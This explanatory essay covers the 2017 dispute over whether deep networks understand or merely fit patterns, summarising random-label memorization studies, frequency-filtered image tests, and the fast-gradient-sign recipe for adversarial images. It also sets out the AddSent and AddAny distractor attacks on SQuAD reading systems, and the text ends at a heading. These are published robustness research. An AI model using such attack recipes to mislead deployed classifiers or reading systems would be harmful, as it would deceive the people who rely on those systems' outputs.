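# Understanding or pattern fitting? The 2017 dispute over deep learning and what it implied for the pace of AI

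## What was in dispute in 2017

Deep learning trains an artificial neural network, a program made of many layers of simple connected units, by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match a large collection of examples. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams described the core of the training procedure in 1986. Deep learning had limited practical success until 2012, when Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto used it to beat the best existing programs at recognising objects in photographs. By the end of 2017 deep networks also led in speech recognition, machine translation and the board game Go, and companies were spending billions of dollars to hire people who could build them.

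Researchers disagreed about whether the networks behind these successes had begun to understand the material they processed or had only fitted the statistics of their examples very closely. The disagreement mattered outside philosophy because many people thought that if the networks only fitted patterns, the rapid progress would stop until someone found a new idea.

### How a network learns and how researchers score it

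In *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), James Somers explained the training procedure with a program that tells whether a photograph contains a hot dog. A black-and-white picture 100 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall enters the network as 10,000 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, and each number goes to one unit of the first layer. Every unit passes its number to the units of the next layer, multiplied by a weight specific to that connection. After a few layers the signal reaches two final units, one for "hot dog" and one for "not hot dog", and the larger number gives the network's output. If the second layer has 3,000 units and each connects to every pixel, the first set of connections alone has 30 million weights. The weights start out random, and nobody sets them by hand.

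Now suppose the first training picture shows a piano and the "hot dog" unit lights up anyway. The gap between the output and the correct label is the error. A procedure called backpropagation starts at the last two units and works down through the layers, computing how much each weight contributed to the error. Each weight then moves a little in the direction that reduces it:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

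Here *w* is one weight, *E* is the error, and *η* is a small number that sets the step size. Suppose a weight of 0.8 multiplies an input of 0.5, and the unit's output should be 0. The output is 0.4, so the squared error is 0.16. The slope of the error is 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, so with a step size of 0.1 the weight falls to 0.76 and the error to about 0.144. Training repeats this for all the weights at once, over millions of pictures. In *Deep learning*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compared the error to a hilly landscape in which each position is one setting of all the weights. The method is called gradient descent because it moves downhill.

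A low error on the training pictures proves little, because a network with that many weights might have stored them. Researchers therefore hold back some of the labelled pictures, called the test set, and score the trained network on those. Generalization means good performance on examples outside the training set.

The standard theory behind test scores assumes that training and test examples come independently from the same source, as *Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains. Without some such assumption, success in training doesn't guarantee success on the test. A lecturer at the University of British Columbia gave students the extreme case of an adversary who takes the training data and flips every label.

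Milder cases are more troublesome because they are easy to miss. If all the hot dogs in the collection came from one diner that serves them on checked paper, a network could score almost perfectly by detecting the paper, because the test pictures would come from the same diner. An ordinary test score would not show whether the network was detecting sausages or paper. The paper is a surface cue, a feature that predicts the right answer in this dataset without being what makes the answer right. A network that relied on it would fail when the hot dog was served on a white plate. The change from paper to plate is an example of distribution shift, a difference in kind between the test examples and the training examples.

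### What the systems could and could not do

At the end of 2017 the best systems transcribed telephone speech with about 95 percent accuracy, which Tech Monitor reported as equal to human performance. A program had beaten a world champion at Go the year before, and its successor AlphaGo Zero had learned the game without human examples. But skill at one task rarely carried over to similar tasks. A captioning program that correctly described a pile of doughnuts on a table also described a girl brushing her teeth as a boy holding a baseball bat. Changing a single pixel could make an image classifier fail. Psychologist Gary Marcus's *Deep Learning* (2018), a critical appraisal of the field, described how a network that had mastered the brick-breaking video game Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle to a different height. BloombergQuint's *Artificial Intelligence Still Isn't a Game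 Changer* (2017) quoted a warning from Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) that "performance may degrade dramatically if the task is modified even slightly". By contrast, the report said, a person who can read Chinese characters probably also understands spoken Chinese, knows something about Chinese culture and can make good recommendations at a Chinese restaurant.

### Two readings and three questions

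On the pattern-fitting reading, the failures were evidence that the successes did not involve understanding either. If the captioning program had any grasp of girls and toothbrushes, it would not have put a baseball bat in the caption, so it probably had no grasp of doughnuts either. Somers called neural networks "thoughtless fuzzy pattern recognizers". Michael I. Jordan, a professor at Berkeley, went further, saying "There is no real intelligence there" in a New York Times report that the Las Vegas Sun (2018) carried.

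People who saw the beginnings of understanding pointed to what networks had learned internally. In an image classifier, units in the lowest layer come to respond to edges, units above them to corners and shapes, and units near the top to something like an open bun. Programmers don't specify any of these features. Networks trained on text develop a similar structure. They assign each word a long list of numbers, called a vector, and adjust the vectors so that words that occur near one another get similar ones. Subtracting the vector for "France" from the vector for "Paris" and adding the vector for "Italy" gives a result close to the vector for "Rome". Hinton thought brains work this way too. In his view, a thought is a big pattern of neural activity, and a vector can describe such a pattern exactly.

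Experiments can bear on this disagreement only if both terms have testable meanings. For the purpose of forecasting ability, a system understands a task if it still succeeds when surface details change, when parts are recombined, and when it is asked about causes. A system is pattern fitting if its success depends on statistical regularities in the training data and it fails when those regularities change but the task does not. Both come in degrees, so a classifier may cope with new lighting but fail at a new camera angle.

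Much of the argument at the time treated separate questions as one. One was whether a machine can experience or mean anything. The philosopher John Searle had argued that it cannot, using his Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a man produces correct Chinese answers by following a rulebook but understands none of them. Hinton told Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* that present models are conscious, which most of his field disputes. The question remains open, but the answer does not affect how a model scores on any test.

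Two questions remain that experiments can address: whether a network represents the structure of its task, and whether its success survives distribution shift. The answer to one doesn't settle the other. The Paris-and-Rome arithmetic shows that the vectors encode some geography, yet a translation program that uses them may still garble an unusual sentence. A network may also pass a test with altered pictures only because its programmers added altered pictures to the training set. The test then no longer involves a distribution shift, and passing it reveals little about what the network represents.

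Experimenters had several ways to learn more about a system than an ordinary test score shows. The simplest is to change an input without changing the task, for instance by adding faint noise to a photograph or an irrelevant sentence to a passage. If a person would still answer correctly but the system errs, the altered input is called an adversarial example. A harder test is to present familiar parts in new combinations. A person who learns a new verb can immediately use it in the past tense, in a question, and with "twice" after it. Linguists and psychologists call this systematic compositionality, the ability to use a new part at once in every combination that the known rules allow.

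Questions about causes test whether a system has learned more than correlations. In Marcus's example, height and vocabulary rise together across a population because children grow while they learn words. A system that has only the correlation has no basis for predicting that a growth hormone wouldn't change a child's vocabulary. Researchers can also record a network's internal activity to see whether some unit tracks a property that matters to the task but that the labels didn't include. And they can test whether a network learns a new task from only a handful of examples. Somers contrasted a two-year-old, who can learn to recognize a hot dog after seeing one, with a network that might need 40 million pictures.

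### From a reading to a forecast

The pessimistic forecast has the form of an argument, though few people wrote it out in full:

1. Present deep networks only fit patterns.
2. General ability, the kind that copes with unfamiliar problems, needs more than pattern fitting.
3. More data and more computation, applied to the same methods, will not supply what is missing.
4. So progress will slow until someone makes a conceptual advance.

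Worries about a slowdown were common. Somers asked whether researchers had "wrung nearly all we can out of backprop" and thought a plateau might follow if they had. Marcus wrote of a wall. In MIT Technology Review's *Progress in AI isn’t as Impressive as You Might Think* (2017), Michael Wooldridge, head of computer science at Oxford, saw an AI bubble and wondered whether it would burst or deflate.

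Nearly all the experiments of the period bear on premise 1. A network that fails when researchers change surface details of the input, recombine its parts or ask about causes has been fitting patterns, at least in that respect. A network whose internal units track the structure of the task is evidence against the premise. Each result applies only to one network of one size, trained on one dataset.

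Premise 2 concerns what tasks demand, so the relevant evidence is performance on new tasks from few examples, and on work that nobody has turned into a dataset. Marcus asked how to free a rope from the spokes of a bicycle, and remarked that no training set would supply the answer. His example applies well to the networks of the time, each of which learned a single task from examples collected for it. It applies less well to a network trained on a large share of everything people have written, including text about bicycle repair. Premise 2 could also be true but matter little to the pace of progress if training sets grow broad enough to include most of the tasks people care about.

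The remaining premise, premise 3, matters most to the forecast and had the least evidence behind it. To test it, researchers would have to repeat the same measurement with larger networks and more data and see whether the failures shrink. Marcus had tried something like this in 1997. His networks could not extend a simple rule to numbers unlike those in training, and adding units or layers did not help, but the networks were tiny. He also granted that with infinite data and infinite computing power "there might be little need for any other technique". So the disagreement was partly about how much a very large but finite amount of data and computing power could achieve.

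Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion depends on how long a conceptual advance would take. It might take thirty years or eight months, and the argument doesn't establish which. The pessimists could cite backpropagation, which had taken 26 years to achieve its first great success. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT whose group was working on alternatives, guessed that his own ideas "might take another couple decades".

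Optimists read the same history differently. Backpropagation had hardly changed between 1986 and 2012, but computers had become faster and datasets larger. Training already produced representations that captured real structure, and these got better with scale. General ability might consist of more and better representations of the same sort, in which case progress would continue without any new idea. In WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), Hinton recalled that most computer scientists had once thought, wrongly, that it was impossible to learn anything complicated from random connection strengths without a lot of innate structure. Still, the optimistic argument also had a gap in 2017. Scale had worked for recognising objects and sounds, but the networks had achieved much less in reasoning, so it was a leap to expect scale to work there too.

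A person's view on whether networks understand or merely fit patterns does not determine how fast they expect AI to progress. Someone who thinks networks merely fit patterns can still expect fast progress, because so much useful work consists of patterns. It is also possible to think that networks form real representations and expect the present method to reach its limits. Hinton was the most famous person to hold roughly this second combination of views in 2017.

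### Hinton's doubts about backpropagation

In mid-September 2017, at an AI conference in Toronto, Hinton told the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation. Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017) quoted his advice: "My view is throw it all away and start again." He thought large further advances would probably require entirely new methods, and that the future depended on some graduate student who distrusted everything he had said. Other scientists at the conference disagreed and expected backpropagation to keep a central role.

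He had a technical reason for some of this. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images, have a built-in way to recognise an object wherever it sits in the frame, but no built-in way to recognise one that turns, tilts or recedes. In a paper with Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst, which Marcus quotes, Hinton argued that a network must therefore either duplicate its feature detectors on a grid that grows exponentially or train on an exponentially larger set of labelled pictures. If an object can vary in four ways, with ten settings each, there are 10,000 combinations to cover, and a fifth way raises the number to 100,000. This argument supports premise 3 better than a list of failures does, because it explains why more data would be a poor remedy.

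Hinton's own remedy was the "capsule", a group of units modelled on the columns of neurons in the cortex, which he hoped would let a network recognise an object from a new viewpoint. Capsules had not improved results much when Somers visited him that year. "This thing just has to be right," Hinton said, and called the fact that it did not work "a temporary annoyance". He also complained that most conference papers offered minor variations on existing methods, when researchers should be asking what those methods did badly.

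He kept looking for a replacement, and in 2022 he proposed another training procedure, the forward-forward algorithm. Meanwhile, developers kept using backpropagation, which he had wanted to throw away, to train the leading systems, including the chatbots that changed his outlook. Hamilton (2023) reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* that by May 2023 Hinton was having serious second thoughts about the technology he had helped create. He later told Persuasion that language models start with no innate knowledge of language, see a great deal of it, and end up knowing grammar extremely well. At least for grammar, this success with backpropagation answers premise 3.

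Both readings still have supporters. In Infobae's *Geoffrey Hinton advierte sobre el futuro* (2026), Hinton argues that a model's fabrications do not prove that it lacks understanding, since people also confabulate, and the psychologist Steven Pinker agrees with him that researchers underestimated language models. Marcus, in *The Pope appears to understand AI better than Geoffrey Hinton does*, still calls the outputs of such models mimicry. He objects that very different mechanisms can produce similar outputs, so reading the outputs alone cannot settle whether a model understands.

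## Image classifiers tested with random labels and filtered pictures

The deep learning boom began in 2012 with a success in image recognition, so evidence that image classifiers had learned the wrong thing would have weakened the optimists' case in other areas too. Researchers looked for such evidence in two experiments. One gave networks random labels, from which there was nothing to learn, and the other filtered the pictures but left the objects in them recognizable.

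### The random-label experiment

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cats and trucks. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every training label with one drawn at random, so one truck might be labeled "frog" and another "cat". They trained a small version of the convolutional network Inception, with about 1.65 million weights, on these labels without changing the training procedure.

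With random labels, the network reached 100 percent accuracy on the training pictures but only 9.78 percent on the test pictures, about what guessing among ten classes would give. With the true labels and otherwise the same conditions, it scored 85.75 percent on the test set. That rose to about 89 percent when the researchers also trained it on randomly cropped copies of the pictures.

Results were similar on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network fitted 95.20 percent of the random labels but classified only 0.11 percent of the test pictures correctly. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones. Networks could also fit random labels to pictures of pure noise.

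Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network as small as two layers and 2*n* + *d* weights can reproduce any labelling of *n* examples that consist of *d* numbers each. The 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, cropped to 28 pixels square in three colours, have 2,352 numbers each, so 102,352 weights are enough, about a sixteenth of the number in the Inception network.

### Why the standard explanations failed

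Learning theorists had several explanations of why a trained model does well on new examples, and the best known relied on the model's limits. If a family of models can produce only a few of the possible labellings of the training pictures, a good fit to the true labels is unlikely to be luck. A measure called Rademacher complexity makes this precise. Toss a coin to give each of *n* pictures the label +1 or −1, find the model in the family that best matches the tosses, and average the match over many rounds:

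$$R(H) = \operatorname*{average}_{\sigma}\; \max_{h \in H}\; \frac{\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n h(x_n)}{n}$$

Here *R* is the complexity, *H* is the family of models, *σᵢ* is the toss for picture *i*, and *h(xᵢ)* is a model's output for that picture. If the value is near 0, the family cannot match noise, and the theory guarantees that the test error will be close to the training error. If the value is near 1, the family can match any noise, and the theory gives no useful guarantee. The random-label experiment measures this quantity almost directly and implies a value of about 1. An older measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that a family can label in every possible way, and it fails for the same reason.

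Another explanation relied on stability, meaning that the trained model changes little when someone swaps one training example for another. But the usual measure, uniform stability, doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't explain why the model scored 85.75 percent with true labels and 9.78 percent with random ones.

That left regularization, meaning techniques that discourage a network from fitting its examples too closely. When Zhang and colleagues turned off all of these techniques on ImageNet, test accuracy with true labels fell from 77.84 to 59.80 percent. This was a large loss, but guessing would have given 0.1 percent. Regularization helped the networks generalize but was not the main reason they did.

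Both runs used the same network, pictures and training procedure; only the labels differed. An explanation of generalization therefore has to refer to the data as well as the network.

### Patterns before noise

The experiment shows that a network can memorize 50,000 arbitrary labels when there is nothing else to learn. It doesn't show what the network does when the labels follow a rule, so it doesn't support the conclusion that deep networks succeed by memorizing.

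A good test score with true labels doesn't rule out memorization either, because some methods memorize and still generalize. The nearest-neighbour method stores every training example and gives a new picture the label of the stored pictures closest to it. To find out whether networks do something similar, researchers had to compare how the networks learn from real data with how they learn from noise.

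In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared how a network learns from real pictures and from noise. They trained the network for one pass through the data, repeated this from 100 random starting points, and counted how often it got each example wrong. With real pictures, it got some examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, as one would expect if the easy examples fit a common pattern. With noise, all the examples were about equally hard.

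They also gave random labels to between 20 and 80 percent of the training examples. Accuracy on held-out pictures with correct labels peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as it fitted the random labels. So the network learned the general pattern first and the exceptions later. Dropout, a regularization technique that switches off random units during training, slowed memorization with little harm to learning from real data. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) concluded that the evidence for this order of learning was sufficient.

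*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) proposed a mechanism for how networks generalize. Each training step averages the weight changes that would reduce the error on individual examples, so changes that help many examples grow larger than those that help only one. In the paper's toy case, a model multiplies each of six inputs by a weight and adds the results, with all weights starting at zero. Each of four training examples has a private input, which no other example uses, and all four share the sixth input. The shared weight grows four times as fast as each private one, so training ends with 0.8 on the shared weight and 0.2 on each private weight. For a fifth, unseen example whose correct output is −1, the model gives −0.8. Without the shared input, training puts a weight of 1 on each private input, and the model fits its four training examples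 perfectly but gives 0 for the fifth.

These results are evidence against rote memorization, but they are consistent with pattern fitting. A pattern that many examples share may still be a surface cue, like the checked paper under the hot dogs, and a network will learn it early in training.

### Adversarial images

There was already reason to suspect that image classifiers relied on the wrong patterns. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had found that changes too small to see could make a network misclassify a photograph. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple recipe for such changes. Backpropagation can compute how the error depends on each pixel as well as on each weight. The recipe moves every pixel one tiny step in the direction that increases the error:

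$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here *x* is the picture, *y* its correct label, *θ* the network's weights, *J* the error and *ε* the size of the step.

Such small changes have a large effect because there are so many of them. A colour picture 32 pixels square consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose the recipe changes each by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights leading to some unit have an average size of 0.1. If every change pushes the unit's input in the same direction, the input shifts by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.1, or about 3. The effects of random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.

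One network misclassified 89.4 percent of handwritten digits that were altered noticeably but still readable to people. Its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6 percent. The same altered picture often fools networks with different designs and different training pictures, so the weakness is not specific to one training run.

Goodfellow and colleagues compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work well on ordinary pictures but are exposed as fake on unusual ones. But they also thought it somewhat misguided to single out deep networks for blame, since much simpler models have the same weakness. Adding altered pictures to the training set, known as adversarial training, cut the error rate on such pictures from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. When the retrained network misclassified a picture, its average confidence was still 81.4 percent.

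### Filtering frequencies out of pictures

High test scores and adversarial failures seemed hard to reconcile. In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* (November 2017), Jo and Bengio suggested that training and test pictures share many superficial statistics, so a network can score well on both by learning those statistics. To test this, they needed pictures of the same objects with different statistics.

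They used the Fourier transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of striped wave patterns. Broad stripes, the low frequencies, carry the overall light and shade, and narrow stripes carry fine detail. Removing some of the stripes and adding up the rest gives a slightly degraded picture of the same scene. Their radial mask keeps only the frequencies within a distance *r* of the centre of the frequency grid, where the lowest ones lie:

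$$X_{\text{radial}} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\left(\mathcal{F}(X) \circ M_r\right)$$

*F* is the Fourier transform, *F*⁻¹ turns the result back into a picture, and *M_r* is a grid, with ones inside the circle and zeros outside, that multiplies the frequencies one by one. For CIFAR-10 they set *r* to 11, which keeps a little over a third of the frequencies. Their random mask deletes each frequency with 10 percent probability. They drew this mask once and applied it to every picture, so the whole collection shared the same statistical peculiarity.

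This gave them three versions of CIFAR-10. They trained a network on each version and tested it on all three. The table gives the percentage of errors for their deepest network, which had 200 layers. The gap is the difference between the best and worst result in each column.

| Test pictures | Trained on unfiltered | Trained on radial | Trained on random | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
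| Unfiltered | 5.22 | 6.35 | 6.47 | 5.37 |
| Radial | 23.37 | 7.07 | 34.19 | 7.25 |
| Random | 11.26 | 17.09 | 5.90 | 6.30 |
| Gap | 18.15 | 10.74 | 28.29 | 1.88 |

A network trained on ordinary pictures made more than four times as many errors when the fine detail was missing. A network trained on the radial pictures misclassified only 7.07 percent of them, so the remaining information was enough for the task, and the first network had come to depend on detail it did not need. The pattern was the same on a second collection, photographs of house numbers, but the worst gap was smaller, at 7.89 percentage points.

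Jo and Bengio repeated all their experiments with a 92-layer network. More than doubling the depth narrowed the gap for ordinary training pictures from 20.21 to 18.15 points but left the worst gap almost unchanged, at 28.27 points against 28.29. This is a rare early test of the pessimists' premise that more computation with the same methods will not supply what is missing, and the result supported it. The test was small, though, covering two depths of one design and a single random starting point.

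The comparison with people is weaker than the one between networks. Jo and Bengio printed sample pictures to show that the objects were still recognizable, but did not measure how many errors people make on them. They also warned that comparing a network's generalization with a person's is unfair, because a person has seen objects under an enormous variety of lighting, viewpoints and obstructions. Someone who recognizes a blurred truck has seen trucks in fog and from far away. Some of the human advantage may come from more varied experience rather than a different way of learning.

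### A cure or a patch?

The last column of the table supports that idea. When Jo and Bengio trained a network on all three versions together, the gap almost disappeared. But they thought the network had probably learned "a superficial robustness" to the kinds of picture in its training set, much as adversarial training protects against some attacks but not others, and that another alteration might produce a new gap.

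Their experiment cannot show whether they were right, because training on all three versions of the images left no distribution shift to measure. Testing on another filter, kept out of training, would have been more informative, since a network that had only adapted to the training versions would fail on it, while one that had overcome the underlying weakness would not.

A later experiment suggests that training on altered copies of pictures can help a network learn useful features even when the labels are random. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) repeated the random-label experiment but trained the network on cropped, flipped, recoloured and blended copies of each picture. The network still memorized all the random labels. The researchers then used the nearest-neighbour method to sort pictures into their true classes, based on the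 features the network had formed below its last layers. This gave 76.2 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 12.4 percent after training without altered copies and 40.6 percent for an untrained network.

Their explanation is that there were too many copies to memorize one by one, so the network had to find what the copies of a picture had in common, and only its last layers stored the random labels. The variety of the training pictures thus produced useful features even though the labels meant nothing. That study did not test an unfamiliar frequency filter, so it does not resolve Jo and Bengio's doubt about such filters. But it is hard to maintain that training on altered copies teaches a network only to tolerate those alterations.

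The difference between patching a classifier and fixing its underlying weakness matters less than it seems for forecasting what classifiers will be able to do. If developers can supply enough variety in the training pictures to cover those that users will submit, a patched classifier will do about as well as a fixed one. The patched classifier will still fail on changes that nobody anticipated, and an attacker can look for those deliberately.

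### Cues that really predict the label

Many researchers had treated adversarial images as a kind of malfunction, a result of chance quirks in the training data or of the huge number of pixels. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the tiny changes alter something informative. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does so after an adversary has made the worst permitted change to the picture. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, the conditions on a feature *f* are:

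$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

Here *ρ* and *γ* are positive numbers, *δ* is a change to the picture and *Δ(x)* is the set of permitted changes. A feature is useful but not robust if it meets the first condition but fails the second for every *γ*. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not.

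To test the theory, they imperceptibly changed a picture of a dog, for example, so that a standard network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". They did the same for the whole training set, with randomly chosen target classes, and trained a new network on these pictures alone. Nearly all the labels would look wrong to a person, yet the new network correctly classified 63.3 percent of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test pictures, compared with 95.3 percent for a normally trained network. In a harder version, they gave every picture of a given class the label of the same other class, so that the visible objects were consistently paired with the wrong label. A network trained on those pictures still scored 43.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

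If the changes had been meaningless, the new network could not have learned anything from them that applied to real cats. So photographs of cats must contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that distinguish them from photographs of dogs. Ilyas and colleagues remark that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. They allow that some adversarial images may have other causes.

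Researchers call reliance on such cues shortcut learning. Texture, such as the look of fur, is a more visible cue. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture, and that a stronger bias towards shape improves both accuracy and robustness. As with the filtered pictures, the bias depends at least partly on training, so it isn't a fixed limit of the networks.

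These results support the view that the image classifiers of 2017 were fitting patterns, though in a less dismissive form than critics often gave it. The networks had found real regularities in the photographs, including some that people miss, but nothing led them to rely more on the regularities that hold when a picture's surface appearance changes.

### Memorization and robustness in 2025 and 2026

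Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) write in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* that it is still not satisfactorily understood why networks that could memorize their data generalize instead. They trained networks on data with some or all of the labels randomized, then classified test pictures from the activity of the inner layers rather than from the networks' own outputs. In the best case for one network on CIFAR-10, this more than doubled the accuracy on true labels. A network that classifies poorly after memorizing may therefore still hold much of the information needed to classify well.

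In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) tested how networks that memorize random labels classify new pictures. They trained 20 networks from different random starting points on the same random labels. The networks agreed on the training pictures but gave conflicting answers on new ones, with growing confidence. Networks trained on true labels largely agreed on both. This makes it unlikely that memorizing networks classify a new picture by finding the nearest training picture under a shared measure of similarity, since they would then agree on new pictures too.

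Attri and Guth also found that a network needed fewer passes through the data to fit 95 percent of its labels when it had more training examples, so memorizing isn't simply a matter of storing each example separately. The number of passes followed the formula *a* + *b*/*n*, where *n* is the number of examples. For random labels, *a* was about 35 and *b* about 75,000, so the network needed roughly 59 passes with 3,125 pictures and 36 with 50,000. In 2017, Arpit and colleagues had instead reported that larger collections took more passes. Attri and Guth can't yet explain why adding unrelated examples reduces the number of passes.

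Adversarial images also remain a problem, at least for networks of the kind in use in 2017. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) argue that Ilyas and colleagues explained only some of them. For each network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting weights. If an altered picture also changes the output of the other four, it probably exploits a predictive feature that all five learned. If it changes only the original network's output, they call it an adversarial bug, meaning a weakness specific to that network's weights.

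Both kinds were common. Weak attacks often exploited bugs, while stronger ones mostly exploited predictive features. Bugs are also fragile. When the researchers slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured pictures made to fool only one network, that network classified them correctly again about 86 percent of the time, whereas ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label about 95 percent of the time. Adversarial training protected well against bugs but failed once the changes were large enough to alter the predictive features, at about an eighth of the full brightness range on CIFAR-10. These tests used small pictures and network designs from 2016 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the largest vision models of 2026.

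## Reading-comprehension systems tested with distracting sentences

Text has no equivalent of the invisible noise that fools image classifiers. Replacing one word in a paragraph can change its meaning, and with it the correct answer to a question. In 2017 two Stanford researchers avoided this problem by leaving the paragraph unchanged and adding a sentence at the end that looked like an answer to the question but was about something else. They tested systems that had come close to human scores on the leading test of reading comprehension.

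### The test and its scoring

That test was the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) described in *SQuAD*. They paid online workers to read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, write up to five questions about each paragraph, and mark the answers in the text. They disabled copying and pasting, and encouraged the workers to phrase questions in their own words. The dataset contains 107,785 questions, and every answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of words from the paragraph. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity", a single word from a paragraph on the weather.

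SQuAD has two scores. Exact match is the percentage of answers that are identical to one of the workers' answers. The F1 score also gives credit for partial overlap. If *P* is the share of the system's words that belong to the correct answer, and *R* is the share of the correct answer's words that the system included, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose the correct answer is "John Elway" and a system returns "quarterback John Elway". Then *P* is 2/3, *R* is 1 and F1 is 0.8, while the exact-match score is 0. The overall F1 is the average over all questions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

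Rajpurkar and colleagues' simple statistical model, which used hand-designed features, scored 51.0. Its performance fell as the grammar of the question differed more from that of the sentence containing the answer, but people's performance did not. By mid-2017 the best deep network had reached 84.7, compared with 91.2 for people.

### How AddSent builds a distracting sentence

Robin Jia and Percy Liang, a co-creator of SQuAD, doubted that these systems understood what they read. A system could do well by looking for a phrase of the right type, such as a name or a date, close to words from the question. Jia and Liang tested for this shortcut in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), using a procedure they called AddSent.

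Their main example is a paragraph about Super Bowl 50. It mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and the question asks for the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. A system called BiDAF Ensemble correctly answered "John Elway". AddSent then works as follows:

1. A program alters the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. Here 38 becomes 37, and Super Bowl XXXIII becomes Champ Bowl XXXIV.
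2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, from a list that covers 26 types. For a person, the fake answer is "Jeff Dean".
3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement.
4. Five online workers each correct the statement's grammar. Three others discard any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the correct answer.

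The resulting sentence was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." It has no bearing on Elway's age or on Super Bowl XXXIII, but when Jia and Liang added it to the end of the paragraph, the system changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

Up to five versions of a sentence can survive the last step. In AddSent, the researchers try each one on the system and count only the worst answer. In AddOneSent, a milder variant, they add one surviving sentence, chosen at random, without first trying it on the system.

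### Results for systems and people

Jia and Liang ran both versions on 1,000 SQuAD questions. They developed the method on four systems, then tested it on twelve others to check that it worked more widely. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Paragraphs | Average of sixteen systems | People |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| AddSent (worst of up to five sentences) | 36.4 | 79.5 |
| AddOneSent (one random sentence) | 46.6 | 89.2 |

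The most robust system scored only 46.6 on AddSent. When one of the four main systems switched from an exactly correct answer to a wrong one, it took the new answer from the added sentence 96.6 percent of the time.

People also lost 13.1 points on AddSent, which would weaken the result if the added sentences had misled them. Jia and Liang argue that most of this loss comes from the occasional mistakes people make on any text, since AddSent gives them up to five chances to make one. If a group of workers gets 5 percent of questions wrong whatever the last sentence is, the chance that at least one of five such groups gets a given question wrong is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. A trained network normally gives the same answer to the same text, so it has no such random errors to add up.

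For this reason they consider AddOneSent the fairer comparison. People's scores fell 3.4 points on it, while the systems' scores fell an average of 28.8. People's mistakes on AddSent support this explanation, since only 27.3 percent of their new wrong answers came from the added sentence.

The questions on which BiDAF Ensemble resisted the attack also suggest that it relied on matching words. In 41.5 percent of these cases, four consecutive words of the question appeared in the original paragraph, compared with 21.0 percent of the cases where it failed. It also did better on short questions. Changing one word of a short question leaves the added sentence with few words in common with it, so the sentence is less likely to mislead the model.

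Another attack, AddAny, adds ten words of gibberish to the passage. It starts with random common words and goes through them one at a time, trying 20 other common words and every word of the question in each position. It keeps whichever word lowers the system's expected score most. This reduced the average F1 of the four main systems from 75.7 to 6.7. When Jia and Liang allowed only common words and none from the question, the average still fell to 46.1.

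AddAny is weaker evidence of a shared fault than AddSent, because its search exploits the peculiarities of one system. Its gibberish cut the single BiDAF network's score to 4.8, but the same gibberish left another system, Match-LSTM, at 58.4. AddSent's sentences transferred between systems much better.

### Too sensitive or too stable

Jia and Liang call this failure overstability and distinguish it from the oversensitivity of image classifiers, which treat a picture as different after noise is added even though its content is unchanged. The reading systems instead treat texts with different meanings as equivalent, responding in much the same way to a statement that Tesla moved to Chicago in 1880 and to one that Tadakatsu moved there in 1881.

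The failures of image classifiers and reading systems are both forms of pattern fitting, but they need different fixes. An image classifier should learn to ignore small changes, while a reading system has to notice some and ignore others, depending on whether they alter the meaning. For example, "1790s" means the same as "nineties of the 18th century", though it looks more like "1780s", which is a different decade.

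### Training on distractors

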